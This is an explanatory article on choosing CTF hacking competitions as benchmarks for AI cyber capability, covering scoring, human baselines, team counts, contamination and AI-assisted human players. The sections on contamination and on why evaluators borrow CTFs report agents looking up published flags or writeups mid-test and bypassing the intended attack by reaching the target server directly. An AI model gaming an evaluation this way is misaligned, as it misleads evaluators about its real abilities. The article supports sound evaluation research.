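# How Hacking Competitions Are Chosen as Benchmarks for AI

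## What hacking competitions are and why AI evaluators use them

A Capture the Flag (CTF) competition, named after the outdoor game, is a computer security contest in which teams attack programs, websites and encrypted messages prepared by the organisers. Each successful attack yields a secret string of text, the flag, which the team hands in for points. The hacker conference DEF CON has hosted a famous CTF since 1996, according to *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) counted 192 online competitions in the first eight months of 2025.

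Since about 2023, researchers have also given these challenges to AI systems to find out how well they can hack. OpenAI's December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2-Codex (the safety report that accompanies the model) has a section on professional-level CTF challenges, and US government testers use them too. The choice of competition matters because a high score is poor evidence of skill if the contest was easy, if few skilled people took part, or if the answers can be found with a web search.

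### How a competition works

Most CTFs follow the "jeopardy" format, named after the television quiz. The organisers post separate challenges, and teams attempt them in any order. Janse van Rensburg and Baker found that more than 87% of the 879 events they reviewed from 2015 to 2020 used this format. The main alternative is attack-defence, in which teams compete for control of a set of servers, breaking into some while protecting others. Jeopardy challenges suit AI testing better because a researcher can run each one separately from its original contest, even years later.

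A challenge comes as files to download, a remote server to connect to, or both. Organisers sort challenges into categories, and a few turn up nearly everywhere:

- cryptography, where players break a badly made cipher or protocol;
- web, where they attack a website;
- reverse engineering, where they work out what a program does without its source code;
- forensics, where they dig hidden data out of files or recorded network traffic;
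- "pwn", where they take over a running program through a flaw in it;
- miscellaneous, for whatever is left.

Flags follow a published pattern, typically the contest's name followed by text in curly brackets. A team therefore knows at once that it has succeeded, and nobody has to judge the answer. Some organisers fill the brackets with random characters and others with a joke about the challenge. Janse van Rensburg and Baker warn that players who have half of a joke can sometimes guess the rest.

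A challenge's points may be fixed or may fall as more teams solve it, and the first team to solve it often earns a bonus called "first blood". A public scoreboard shows each team's total. Most events last between a day and a few days. Of the 22 prominent events that Janse van Rensburg and Baker studied closely, those that set a range of team sizes allowed at most ten people per team, but several of the big community events had no limit, so a "team" on a scoreboard may be one student or an entire club.

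### One challenge from release to writeup

*NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a 50-point forensics challenge from CSAW, New York University's annual contest. In a simple challenge modelled on it, the organisers release a text file full of numbers, with a one-line story saying that the person who sent it swears it is a QR code. A player wonders whether the numbers might stand for black and white squares, writes a few lines of code to draw them, and scans the picture with a phone. The phone shows a line of text in the contest's flag format. The player submits it, the contest's server compares it with the stored flag, and the team gets 50 points.

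Suppose this was the first correct answer from anyone, and it arrived at 12:09. The challenge then has a first solve time of nine minutes. Suppose also that 400 teams were active, meaning they solved at least one challenge over the weekend rather than only registering. If 300 of them solved this challenge, its solve share is 75%.

A few days later a player posts a writeup, an explanation of how to solve the challenge. It covers what the numbers meant and includes the code and quite possibly the flag. From then on, anyone who finds the page can get the flag in seconds without working out the solution.

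### Who runs the contests, and what they publish

Governments, universities, companies and hobby groups all organise CTFs. The *CTFs* page of CTFtime, a site that ranks teams across competitions, lists contests by Google's security team, the US Air Force, the University of Tokyo's computer society and a group of American high-school students. Some organisers want to teach beginners, some to recruit staff, and others to find out which team is the best in the world.

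Organisers don't always release their materials after a competition. Janse van Rensburg and Baker found official releases of the challenges for 28% of their 22 events and of the solutions for 23%. Some of the released challenges no longer worked, for instance because the website that players had to attack was gone. Six events had detailed data about the competition. These figures are from 2021 and mostly describe large events with an in-person component, so they may not hold for the many small online ones.

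The organisers' policy matters less than one might expect, though, because players publish so many solutions themselves. Writeups are a valued part of CTF culture. CTFtime collects them after a contest ends, and some organisers require one before awarding a prize. Janse van Rensburg and Baker often found plenty of unofficial writeups for events whose organisers had released no solutions.

### Why evaluators borrow them

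Shao and colleagues use CTFs partly because a program can check whether the model has the right flag, while the task still requires a long series of actions on a real computer, unlike a multiple-choice exam. Evaluators usually test an agent, which is a model together with software that lets it run commands and use tools. They place it in an isolated virtual computer and give it the description and files that human players received. The agent works until it submits a correct flag or uses up its allowance of attempts, time or money.

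Benchmarks differ in how they score answers. In *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), the agent scores one for the flag and zero for anything else. When the challenge is to attack a server, for example through a flawed login page, the agent's copy of the files contains a dummy flag and only the server has the real one, so the agent can't score just by reading the files. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which reused *Cybench*, accepted any answer that contained the flag, regardless of capitalization, allowed three submissions and averaged the results of three runs.

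Competitions also provide existing data on human performance to compare with an AI's. Hiring security professionals to spend a day on each of 40 problems would be expensive. For Cybench, Zhang and colleagues copied human teams' first solve times largely from the organisers' leaderboards and chat announcements. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Collecting new human data takes more work. For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), researchers recruited 41 participants at a 24-hour university contest, gave them an AI assistant, and ran autonomous agents on the same new challenges in parallel.

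A correct flag doesn't always prove that the model carried out an attack. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) traced 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges, step by step, to see where each flag came from. They found a demonstrated attack behind 62% to 87% of the captured flags, depending on the benchmark. AI judges made most of these classifications. Security researchers who rechecked a tenth of the cases agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack was demonstrated and 86.7% of the verdicts that none was visible. Some of the remaining flags were obtained without cheating. In 127 cases the flag first appeared in the model's reasoning, and human reviewers decided that the model had worked it out there in 115 of them, remembered it from training in nine and guessed it in one.

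Sometimes the benchmark itself is flawed. While building Cybench, Zhang and colleagues saw an agent skip the intended attack and open a command line on the target server, which they had placed in the same environment as the agent, so they moved the server. Other flaws can make a challenge unsolvable, which lowers every model's score regardless of skill. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) left out ten tasks from another benchmark because the tasks contained errors.

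### Three ways to obtain challenges

Most evaluators reuse old challenges. They collect them into a static benchmark, a fixed set that every model attempts, which makes it possible to compare this year's models with last year's. Three early ones still shape the field:

- InterCode-CTF, which *InterCode* (2023) introduced, has 100 challenges from picoCTF, a contest and practice site that *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) places at high-school level.
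- NYU CTF Bench (2024) has 200 challenges from the CSAW contests of 2017 to 2023, which Shao and colleagues picked from an archive of 568 after checking by hand that they still worked.
- Cybench (2024) has 40 challenges from four professional-level events: one by the company Hack The Box, two by CTF teams (SekaiCTF and GlacierCTF) and one by a government body in Hong Kong, with fields of between about 500 and 4,500 teams.

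InterCode-CTF and Cybench are old by AI standards, but researchers still use them. Milner and colleagues used both in August 2026.

Evaluators can also enter a model in a competition while it is still running, as Lee and colleagues did with five events in 2025. Nobody has published the solutions at that point, and the human results are available the same weekend. But a model released a month later can attempt the same challenges only after the competition has ended, when solutions may be public.

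Evaluators can also write or commission their own challenges and keep them private. The security firm Irregular has its own sets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on the long scenarios of CyScenarioBench, against 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models scored closer together on Irregular's shorter Atomic Challenges, many of which both could already solve. Private challenges come with no human results, so the evaluator has to pay for those separately or do without. Outsiders also have to trust the scores. Zhang and colleagues similarly noted that other researchers could not readily run the CTF tests of OpenAI and the UK's AI Safety Institute because the tests were not open.

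### Contamination and answer retrieval

Published solutions can reach a model by two routes. Contamination means a benchmark's challenges or solutions were in the model's training data, so the model may recall an answer instead of solving the challenge. Answer retrieval happens during the test, when an agent looks up a published flag or solution. Lee and colleagues describe a run in which an agent installed the software package that accompanies NYU CTF Bench, used it to look up the challenge by name, and printed the flag.

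Researchers have not settled on a term for retrieval. Lee and colleagues call it "cheating", while Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, call it "solution contamination", although it does not involve training data. Hamin and Edelman work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre within the standards agency NIST. The centre's records of Cybench runs include four cases of retrieval, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, and NIST shows GPT-5 downloading a writeup and submitting the flag from it.

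Memorisation and retrieval need different remedies. Cutting off the internet stops retrieval but doesn't affect what a model has already memorised. Choosing challenges from after the end of a model's training deals with memorisation, but an agent with a browser can still find last week's writeup. Banning searches also has a drawback, because human players routinely look up techniques during a contest, as Lee and colleagues point out, and nobody objects. Searching spoils the measurement only when it is used to look up the answer to the specific challenge.

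### What evaluators ask of a competition

Anyone choosing among hundreds of contests has to consider who competed, how hard the challenges are, and who has already seen the solutions. The competitors matter because AI models are measured against them, and one of the world's best teams can do much more in an hour than a class of beginners. Difficulty matters because evaluators can't distinguish between models using a set of challenges that every model solves or that none can.

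There seems to be no published standard that covers all three. Evaluators state their own differing rules, usually in a paragraph or an appendix. Zhang and colleagues looked for recent, professional-level events, then scored them on how many challenges still worked, how easy these were to run, and whether they came with good writeups. In a post about the benchmark, they thanked the four organisers for releasing those writeups publicly. Public writeups were a reason for Lee and colleagues to use live events instead of past contests. Their five events had to be international and online, cover a range of categories, give programs access to the contest, and run on CTFd, a common hosting platform. Neither list includes a minimum number of competitors.

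## How many teams competed and how strong they were

Any minimum number of competitors would depend on which human result the evaluator wants to use. A large field gives a finer ranking and a more stable estimate of the share of competitors who solve each challenge. It also shortens the time to the first solve, even when the challenges are no easier, and it may consist mostly of beginners.

### What a larger field adds

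If the same contest took place on another weekend, a slightly different set of teams would turn up, and a slightly different fraction of them would solve each challenge. The standard error measures how much a solve share would vary in this way. For a share p among N active teams, it is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

and about 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value.

*GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports, for example, that 32 of 368 active teams solved Empties, a cryptography challenge in the 2025 qualifying round of ASIS CTF, and rounds the share down to 8%. The 95% confidence interval for that share is about 6% to 12%, using the Wilson method, which is more reliable than the standard formula when there are few solves. If two of only 22 active teams had solved it, the share would have been about the same, but the interval would have been about 3% to 28%. An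 evaluator then couldn't tell whether the challenge defeats nearly everyone or a quarter of teams can solve it.

The benefit of adding teams shrinks quickly, because halving the error takes four times as many teams. In this example, going from 22 active teams to 368 removes about 4.5 points of error, while going from 368 to 3,994, the number active at one of the largest contests of 2025, removes only about one more point.

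Having more teams also makes it easier to estimate how hard an unsolved challenge is. If all 22 teams in a competition fail a challenge, the share of similar teams that would solve it could still be as high as 13%, at 95% confidence. If all 368 teams in a competition fail, that share is probably below 1%.

People choose which contests to enter, so the teams are not the random sample of a wider population that the reasoning above assumes. Results from eight thousand beginners give a very precise estimate of what beginners can do, but adding more beginners reveals nothing about professionals.

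A larger field also gives a finer ranking for the AI. One place is worth 4.5 percentage points among 22 teams and about 0.3 among 368. But the finer ranking is useful only if the challenges separate the teams. AI vs. Humans, a contest organised by the research group Palisade Research and the company Hack The Box in March 2025, had only 20 challenges. According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), 19 human teams solved all of them, so an AI agent with 19 solves could place no higher than 20th. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, list four agents with 19 solves in 20th, 21st, 30th and 33rd place, separated only by speed.

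Speed in turn depended partly on when an entrant started. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) reports that the researcher running Claude's entry started it 32 minutes late while moving into a new apartment. Claude finished 30th, and Anthropic calculates that it would have finished 22nd had it started on time.

### Why first solve times fall as the field grows

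A first solve time is the fastest result among all the teams, so every additional team is another chance to beat it. Suppose that 1% of teams could solve a certain challenge within 30 minutes. The chance that any one team fails to do so is 0.99, and the chance that all N teams fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.99^N

which is about 40% with 50 teams and over 99% with 500. The same challenge would probably go into a benchmark as taking more than half an hour if it came from the small contest, and almost certainly as taking less if it came from the large one.

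The same reasoning shows how exceptional a typical first solver is. If F(t) is the fraction of teams that could finish within time t, the chance that at least one of N teams finishes by then is 1 − (1 − F(t))^N. That chance reaches one half when F(t) is about 0.69/N, so only the fastest 1.4% of teams could match the median first solve time in a field of 50, and only the fastest 0.14% in a field of 500.

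Cybench combines first-solve times from contests with very different numbers of teams. The team counts and times below come from Zhang and colleagues. The values in the last column come from the formula, assuming all four contests drew equally strong teams.

| Competition | Challenges in Cybench | Teams | Range of first solve times | Share of teams able to match a typical first solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
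| Hack The Box (Cyber Apocalypse 2024) | 17 | 4,493 | 2 min to 6 h 8 min | 1 in 6,500 |
| SekaiCTF (2022 and 2023) | 12 | 981 | 11 min to 24 h 54 min | 1 in 1,400 |
| GlacierCTF | 9 | 831 | 5 min to 2 h 39 min | 1 in 1,200 |
| HKCert | 2 | 500+ | 32 min and 52 min | 1 in 720 |

Two challenges in the benchmark, Primary Knowledge from Hack The Box and Eval Me from SekaiCTF, each have a first solve time of 11 minutes. If the teams at the two competitions had been equally strong overall, that time would reflect a much rarer level of skill at Hack The Box than at SekaiCTF, and Primary Knowledge would be the harder challenge.

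The teams probably weren't equally strong, though, so the simple formula fails. Teams that could never have come first don't affect the first solve time. If 400 beginners join a contest of 100 experienced teams, the first solves will come no sooner. First solve times depend on how many teams were capable of a fast solve, which we can't tell from the total of 4,493. For Hack The Box, Zhang and colleagues took the fastest time among the eight teams that solved every challenge, so the benchmark misses any faster solve by the thousands of other teams.

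The first solve of a challenge can come much sooner than a typical one. Reworr and colleagues report that the fastest team solved Empties 25 minutes after its release, while the median for all human teams that solved it was 5 hours 52 minutes. If only 22 of the 368 active teams, picked at random, had played, there would have been a 6% chance of including the fastest team and a 13% chance of including no team that solved the challenge, which would have left it without a first solve time.

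Even among strong teams, solving a challenge first depends on more than skill. The competition-hosting software rCTF deliberately omits bonus points for first solves. Its *Things we will not implement* explains that such points also reward teams for their time zone, size and availability when the contest opens.

An evaluator could instead record when a fixed fraction of active teams, say 1%, had solved a challenge. That would be the 45th solve in a field of 4,493 and the fifth in a field of 500. This time doesn't fall just because more teams of the same quality enter. But adding 400 beginners would make it later without changing the first solve time.

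### Registered teams and active teams

A ranking such as "top 10% of teams" depends on which teams are counted. Many teams register for a contest but never solve a challenge, and some may never look at one. Petrov and Volkov counted 403 registered teams at AI vs. Humans, of which 158 were active. Later that month, Palisade also ran an AI track at Cyber Apocalypse 2025, Hack The Box's annual contest, where 8,129 teams registered and 3,994 were active.

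CAI, an agent whose developers had spent about 500 hours on it, was the best AI entrant at both competitions. The table shows its results alongside those of React&Plan, one of Palisade's own agents, and Claude's results at picoCTF, the contest for high-school students.

| Contest (2025) | Entrant | Place | Challenges solved | Position among registered teams | Position among active teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
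| AI vs. Humans | CAI | 20th | 19 of 20 | top 5% | top 13% |
| Cyber Apocalypse | CAI | 859th | 20 of 62 | top 11% | top 22% |
| Cyber Apocalypse | React&Plan | 3,199th | 2 of 62 | top 39% | top 80% |
| picoCTF | Claude | 297th | 32 of 41 | top 3% | top 5% |

Petrov and Volkov give both versions of CAI's results, rounding 859th place down to "top-10%" and "top-21%". In the abstract, however, they give only the ranking among registered teams, and in the conclusion they write that the best AI "outperforms 90% humans". Comparisons with registered teams can be misleading. React&Plan solved two of the 62 challenges, partly because its software couldn't interact with external machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required, but it still outranked 60% of registered teams.

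Other people also tend to repeat the larger number. Hack The Box reported that the best AI team placed "20th among 403 teams" and elsewhere in the same article called them 403 human teams, although Petrov and Volkov's count included the AI entrants. CyLab Academy's later white paper, *Skill or Shortcut*, also gives "403 human teams". Anthropic counts 161 teams for the same contest, close to the number that were active. Even careful researchers can mix up the totals. Reworr and colleagues write in one place that 36 of 368 teams solved a challenge called Control and in another that 36 of 474 did, but the two totals come from different contests.

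Active teams are usually the better comparison, because a team that never took part is no evidence of what humans can do. But counting only active teams also leaves out those that tried hard and solved nothing, which matters most in the hardest contests. Anthropic reports that Claude solved no challenges at PlaidCTF, one of the most demanding contests, and that about 70% of the teams that entered also solved none. A single solve would have put Claude in roughly the top 30% of entrants, but it might have ranked last among active teams.

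Counting the teams that attempted at least one challenge avoids both problems, if the organisers keep that data. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 958 human teams attempted a challenge at NeuroGrid, a Hack The Box contest in November 2025, and only about 46% of them solved any. Counting only the teams that solved something would have excluded more than half of the human teams that played.

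Team sizes also vary. The 8,129 teams at Cyber Apocalypse had 18,369 players, an average of just over two each. Hack The Box notes that many of the top teams at AI vs. Humans had five members, though a pair came second. Beating 90% of teams may therefore mean beating many people who entered alone.

### How strong the teams were

Anthropic's 2025 results show that the strength of a field can matter much more than its size. In March, Claude was in the top 3% of the 10,460 teams registered for picoCTF. In April, it solved nothing at PlaidCTF or in the qualifying round for DEF CON. In June, it came 39th of about 180 teams, roughly the top 22%, in an invitation-only contest that Airbnb organised for technology companies. The picoCTF field was nearly 60 times as large as Airbnb's, but placing 39th against company teams is arguably more informative about professional skill.

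The strength of the human teams also affects comparisons within a single contest. At NeuroGrid, teams working with AI agents solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams across the whole field, and at 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. Much of the AI advantage across the whole field came from including weaker human teams in the comparison.

A very large field lets an evaluator exclude the beginners and still have plenty of teams left. The top 1% of active teams is about 40 teams at Cyber Apocalypse and one or two at AI vs. Humans. In a field of 22, 1% is less than one team.

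Petrov and Volkov estimated the AI agents' time horizon at Cyber Apocalypse, meaning the human time needed for challenges that the agents solve half the time. Hack The Box measures each participant's time from first opening a challenge's files to submitting the flag, including any breaks. The contest was open to anyone, from casual players to professionals, so they had to decide whose times to use. In the chart behind their main estimate, the experts are the top 1% of human teams. That chart shows a horizon of 1.3 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*.

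Petrov and Volkov then repeated the calculation with narrower and broader groups of top teams as the experts, and found that the estimates "maintain a similar order of magnitude". This is only partly reassuring, because two numbers of the same order of magnitude can differ several times over. Including slower teams should make every challenge look longer. The estimates probably didn't shift more because weak teams rarely solve the hard challenges, so the times for those come from strong teams whatever the cut-off. In the abstract, Petrov and Volkov describe the result as about an hour of effort for "a median human CTF participant", which gives readers little hint that the chart uses the top 1%.

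### What CTFtime weight measures

Evaluators who want a strong field often look at an event's CTFtime weight. Reworr and colleagues, for instance, chose their contests for their high weights. CTFtime uses this number to calculate its yearly team ratings, so that a good result in a respected contest counts for more than the same result in an obscure one.

Players largely set the weights by voting. If an event is open to voting, players can vote from the start of the contest until a week after it ends, according to CTFtime. Voters must belong to one of the previous year's top 50 teams or to a team that scored in the contest. Since 2021, the team must also have taken part in at least two events, and the voter must have joined it before the contest began. The organisers and the winning team can't vote. CTFtime averages teammates' votes into one vote per team.

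Each vote on an event's weight is capped, so a low weight may only mean that a contest is young. The cap is 25 for a new event or one whose weight is below 25. For other events it is 1.5 times last year's weight, or twice last year's weight for attack-defence contests. A new jeopardy contest, however good, can therefore get at most 25 in its first year, 37.5 in its second and about 56 in its third, and it can't pass 80 until its fourth.

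Comments on CTFtime votes suggest that players mostly judge an event's quality and organisation. In one vote from September 2025, which ended at 80.08 out of a possible 99.03, players praised the challenges and asked for more web ones. In another vote that month, for an event with a maximum of 25, one voter gave it 1 and complained that ChatGPT had written the challenge descriptions. CTFtime lists the participating teams as a factor in an event's weight, but the number of teams has little visible effect.

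Among the three contests that Reworr and colleagues entered, those with more teams had lower weights. ASIS CTF's qualifying round had a weight of 96.29 and 368 active teams, CorCTF had a weight of 82.00 and 474 teams, and snakeCTF's qualifying round had a weight of 36.65 and 518 teams. CTFtime's averages for whole series of events show the same pattern. PlaidCTF averages 89.26, Hack The Box's contests average 26.26, and picoCTF, with its ten thousand teams, averages 0.00. HKCert, which had the fewest teams of the contests in Cybench, averages 52.29, about twice the average for Hack The Box, which had the most.

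Nor is weight a measure of difficulty. ångstromCTF, which is mainly for high-school students, averages 58.33, slightly more than Real World CTF at 57.20.

A high weight is still a reasonable hint that good teams entered, because they have rating points to gain, but it doesn't show how hard they tried. At the 2025 ASIS qualifier, The Flat Network Society, then third in CTFtime's world ranking, finished 24th. The team may have had a bad weekend, or only a few members may have played. An alternative rating system, niklasb's *ctf glicko2*, ran into this problem with results from 2016, because some teams bring very different numbers of players to different events. It kept only the top teams from each contest, on the assumption that they had made a serious effort.

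### First place among 22 teams

In November 2025 an AI agent won a four-hour contest at Florida State University in which all the other teams were human. Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues (2026) built the agent on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and describe it in *STRIATUM-CTF*. More than 30 teams registered and 22 were active, including the agent's. The agent scored 215 points, the next two teams scored 205 and 200, and the rest scored below 135.

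Hugglestone and colleagues call this a demonstration of feasibility and don't claim that the agent is better than human experts. The results support their caution. The agent finished 10 points ahead of the runner-up and 15 ahead of third place, and its final solve came seven minutes before the end. In a separate experiment with 15 challenges, its repeated attempts under identical conditions gave different results on five. With the top three teams this close, a second contest could easily have had a different winner.

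Even if the result was no fluke and the agent would beat most teams of this kind, finishing first against 21 opponents gives only a rough idea of how large that majority is. An agent that beats 87% of such teams has about a 5% chance of finishing ahead of 21 opponents picked at random (0.87^21), so first place is compatible with anything from roughly the top 13% upwards. In a field of 368, by contrast, an agent that beats 90% of its opponents has a standard error of only about 1.6 percentage points on that figure.

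It is unusually clear who the opponents were. The 21 teams consisted of undergraduate and graduate students, most of whom had taken the university's course in offensive computer security. An evaluator who wants to compare an agent with trained students could learn more from these teams than from several thousand anonymous ones, especially if the contest were repeated a few times with different challenges.

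### Whether any minimum makes sense

An evaluator can calculate the minimum number of teams needed to measure solve shares from the acceptable error. Measuring a share of around 10% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 active teams. Measuring it to within 5 points takes about 140. A rule of "a few hundred active teams" is therefore defensible for measuring solve shares, although 385 teams would produce only about four solves on a challenge that 1% of teams can solve.

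The same rule makes little sense for first solve times. A minimum of 300 teams would exclude a contest with 60 of the best teams in the world and keep one with 5,000 beginners, even though the first gives a more meaningful time. Evaluators need enough strong teams that the result doesn't depend on whether one particular player was available. CTFtime already uses the previous year's top 50 teams to decide who may vote, and evaluators could use a similar list to count how many established teams were active in a contest. This count would be rough, because some of those teams may put in little effort, but it would be more useful than the total number of registrations.

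A threshold also can't keep the field of teams the same from year to year. In Hack The Box's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, the median solve moved from 26 hours into the contest in 2024 to 13.8 hours in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. The number of teams that solved everything rose from two to fifteen. The challenges, the participants, their preparation and their tools had all changed, and the data don't show how much each change contributed.

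## When the human competitors use AI

AI was one of the tools that changed over those years. Many competitors now have a chatbot or an agent solve challenges for them, so a recent scoreboard may show what people can do with AI rather than what they can do alone. Kabir (2026), a repeat winner of Australia's largest CTF, writes in *The CTF scene is dead* that scoreboards no longer measure human skill cleanly. Evaluators who use such a scoreboard as a human baseline will usually underestimate the model they are testing, because they are comparing it with people who also use AI.

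### What happens to each statistic

A single team using AI can distort a challenge's first solve time. If 400 teams enter and eight of them run an agent that solves a challenge in five minutes, the first solve time is five minutes, even if the other 392 teams take hours. Those eight teams can raise the solve share by at most two percentage points, so AI use has a large effect on solve shares only when it is common.

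By 2026 it probably was common at picoCTF. CyLab Academy, which runs the contest, compared that year's results with the previous five:

| picoCTF | 2021 to 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median first solve time, hard challenges | 40 to 340 min | 5 min |
| Solve rate on hard challenges, whole field | 5–7% | over 18% |
| Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6th to 50th | 71–92% | 100% |
| Points between 1st and 50th place | 1,000 to 5,150 | 0 |

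The top 50 teams of 2026 all solved every challenge, so only speed separated them. A model's rank against such teams means less than it did a year earlier. Claude's performance in the 2025 contest would probably have ranked lower in 2026, possibly behind teams that were using Claude.

It is hard to subtract the effect of AI afterwards. If a fraction a of teams use AI and solve a challenge with probability q, while the rest solve it with probability p, the solve share is

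aq + (1 − a)p

Suppose that unassisted teams still solved 6% of picoCTF's hard challenges in 2026. An overall solve rate of 18% could then mean that 27% of teams used AI and solved half of these challenges, or that 50% of teams used AI and solved 30% of them. To work out the unassisted solve rate from the overall rate, an evaluator needs to know both the share of teams that used AI and the solve rate of those teams, and a scoreboard doesn't show either.

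CyLab Academy didn't record who used AI, so it considered other explanations. It judges that the 2026 challenges were as hard as before, though it didn't check this by reusing old ones. Leaked flags usually produce a late burst of solves among weaker teams, but these solves came from the top teams within minutes of the start. CyLab also argues that a more talented intake would have raised everyone's results, yet only 41% of players who returned after 2023 improved their percentile, compared with 84% of earlier returners. The percentile argument is weak, and less convincing than the sudden drop to five minutes, because a percentile falls whenever the rest of the field improves, for whatever reason.

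*Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (Debono, 2026) also reports that scores have converged, with the gap between the best teams and the rest of the top ten shrinking in every tier of event. Debono blames AI but doesn't test other causes. The scoring rules could explain part of the change, because where a challenge loses value as more teams solve it, a team that misses a popular one falls only a few points behind. Debono's employer, the security firm OtterSec, also has a stake in the matter. It is offering $100,000 to contests that try new formats, and it develops rCTF, contest software whose new version supports the finer-grained scoring Debono recommends.

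### First solve times on 423 Hack The Box machines

The longest record of first solve times comes from Hack The Box's "machines", simulated computers that players race to break into when the company releases them. Each machine has a user flag, for getting into an ordinary account, and a root flag, for taking full control. For *The Death of the CTF*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs collected the first solve times of 423 machines released between March 2017 and October 2025.

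Krell fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the times, which gives a constant percentage change per year. First solve times fell by 16.5% a year for root flags and 16.0% for user flags. At the root flag rate, a first solve that took an hour in 2017 would take about 14 minutes in 2025. The trend is very unlikely to be chance, but release date explains only 12% of the variation in root times (on the logarithmic scale) because machines differ so much.

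Krell also compared machines released before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022:

| Difficulty | Machines before / after | Median first root solve before | Median after | Change, root | Change, user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81 / 43 | 55 min | 29 min | −47% | −41% |
| Medium | 96 / 47 | 106 min | 73 min | −32% | −28% |
| Hard | 66 / 32 | 261 min | 191 min | −27% | +4% |
| Insane | 43 / 15 | 927 min | 303 min | −67% | −22% |

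All four falls in root times are statistically significant, as are the falls in user times for Easy and Medium machines. Comparing the two periods can't show whether root times dropped suddenly after language models arrived, as Krell describes, or fell steadily throughout. The midpoints of the periods are about 4.3 years apart, and a steady fall of 16.5% a year would add up to 54% over that time. Only root times for Insane machines fell by more. Krell sees a steeper slope in the plotted data after 2022 but reports no formal test for a change. Times were also falling before ChatGPT existed, so AI chatbots can't be the whole explanation.

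An alternative explanation is that Hack The Box gained players. Krell argues that this would speed up solves about equally at every difficulty level, but that solves of the hardest machines sped up most. The table supports this only in part, because the fall in solve times gets smaller from Easy to Hard and the figure for Insane is based on 15 recent machines. Growth also wouldn't necessarily affect every level equally. If the share of players who can finish within time t is proportional to t^k, the typical first solve time among N players is proportional to N^(−1/k). Doubling the number of players then halves the time if k is 1, but cuts it by only 29% if k is 2. The number of players would help to settle the question, but Krell's data don't include it.

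Players also had more writeups to learn from. Krell expects these to help mainly with finding a way in, yet on all but the Easy machines, the time between the user flag and the root flag fell by a larger percentage than the time to the user flag. This suggests another cause, but writeups explain both stages, and different players often win the two flags, so the time between them may not be the time anyone spent working. Krell accepts that better conventional tools explain the gradual improvement before 2022, but rules them out as the main cause afterwards because the improvement accelerated, though the study didn't formally test for this acceleration.

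AI has probably contributed to the recent falls, though the study doesn't show how much. Krell, who builds AI systems professionally, acknowledges that the data show only a correlation. The trend is a problem for anyone assembling a benchmark, whatever its cause. A 30-minute first solve time from 2018 doesn't represent the same difficulty as one from 2025, so a time horizon calculated from a mixture of the two has no fixed unit.

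### The strongest teams use AI too

Evaluators can no longer avoid the problem by looking only at elite teams, judging by *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that AI solved all but one of the "pwn" challenges in the 2026 qualifying round of DiceCTF, a contest known for very hard challenges in that category. At Insomni'hack, the top team used AI and solved 27 of 30 challenges. The other three involved a file of about eight gigabytes that the organisers had to hand out physically, a video game on a physical console, and a task that required tricking the organisers in person. At least the last two would be very hard to reuse in a benchmark.

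Macaulay and colleagues, who lead a university's competition programme, draw on published benchmarks, their own play, observation of online forums and three interviews. This evidence shows what is possible at particular events, but not how common it is.

Disqualifications at the 2026 RITSEC contest give a rough count of teams that used AI. The organisers banned the use of AI to solve challenges, and sylvie (2026), who led the challenge design, describes how they enforced the rule. They disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams, including 28 of the 36 participating teams that were in CTFtime's top 50. A field full of highly ranked teams can therefore still be a poor human baseline. The organisers looked mainly at the top of the scoreboard, so these numbers don't prove that strong teams cheat more than weak ones.

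Official records of AI use may miss much of it. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in its 2026 contest for company teams had a designated agent account. Agent accounts submitted only 4.2% of all flags. But a player can get a flag from a chatbot and submit it from an ordinary account, so the share of AI-assisted solves could be much higher.

### Comparisons between people and AI

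In the university contest where researchers gave 41 participants an AI assistant, the best autonomous agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have put it in second place. Its run took about four hours and cost roughly $95 in model fees. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* reports that it outperformed most human teams, but many people on those teams had access to the same Claude models. All the participants in the study had the assistant, so the results don't show how they would have scored without it. The agent was also the best of 12 combinations of software and model, one of which scored 300 points. Each combination had up to three attempts at every challenge.

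The participants' scores partly reflected their skill with AI. Among those who reported little security knowledge but a lot of experience solving security challenges with AI, 91% solved more than one challenge. Among those with neither the knowledge nor the experience, 85% solved at most one.

Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, published in March 2026, explains how the company calculated the 3.2-fold advantage of AI teams over human-only teams at NeuroGrid. The company divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' for each of the 36 challenges, then averaged the 36 ratios. This method gives every challenge equal weight, so challenges that few teams solved can distort the average. If eight of the 958 human teams and four of the 120 AI teams solve a challenge, its ratio is 4.0, and if one more AI team solves it, the ratio rises to 5.0.

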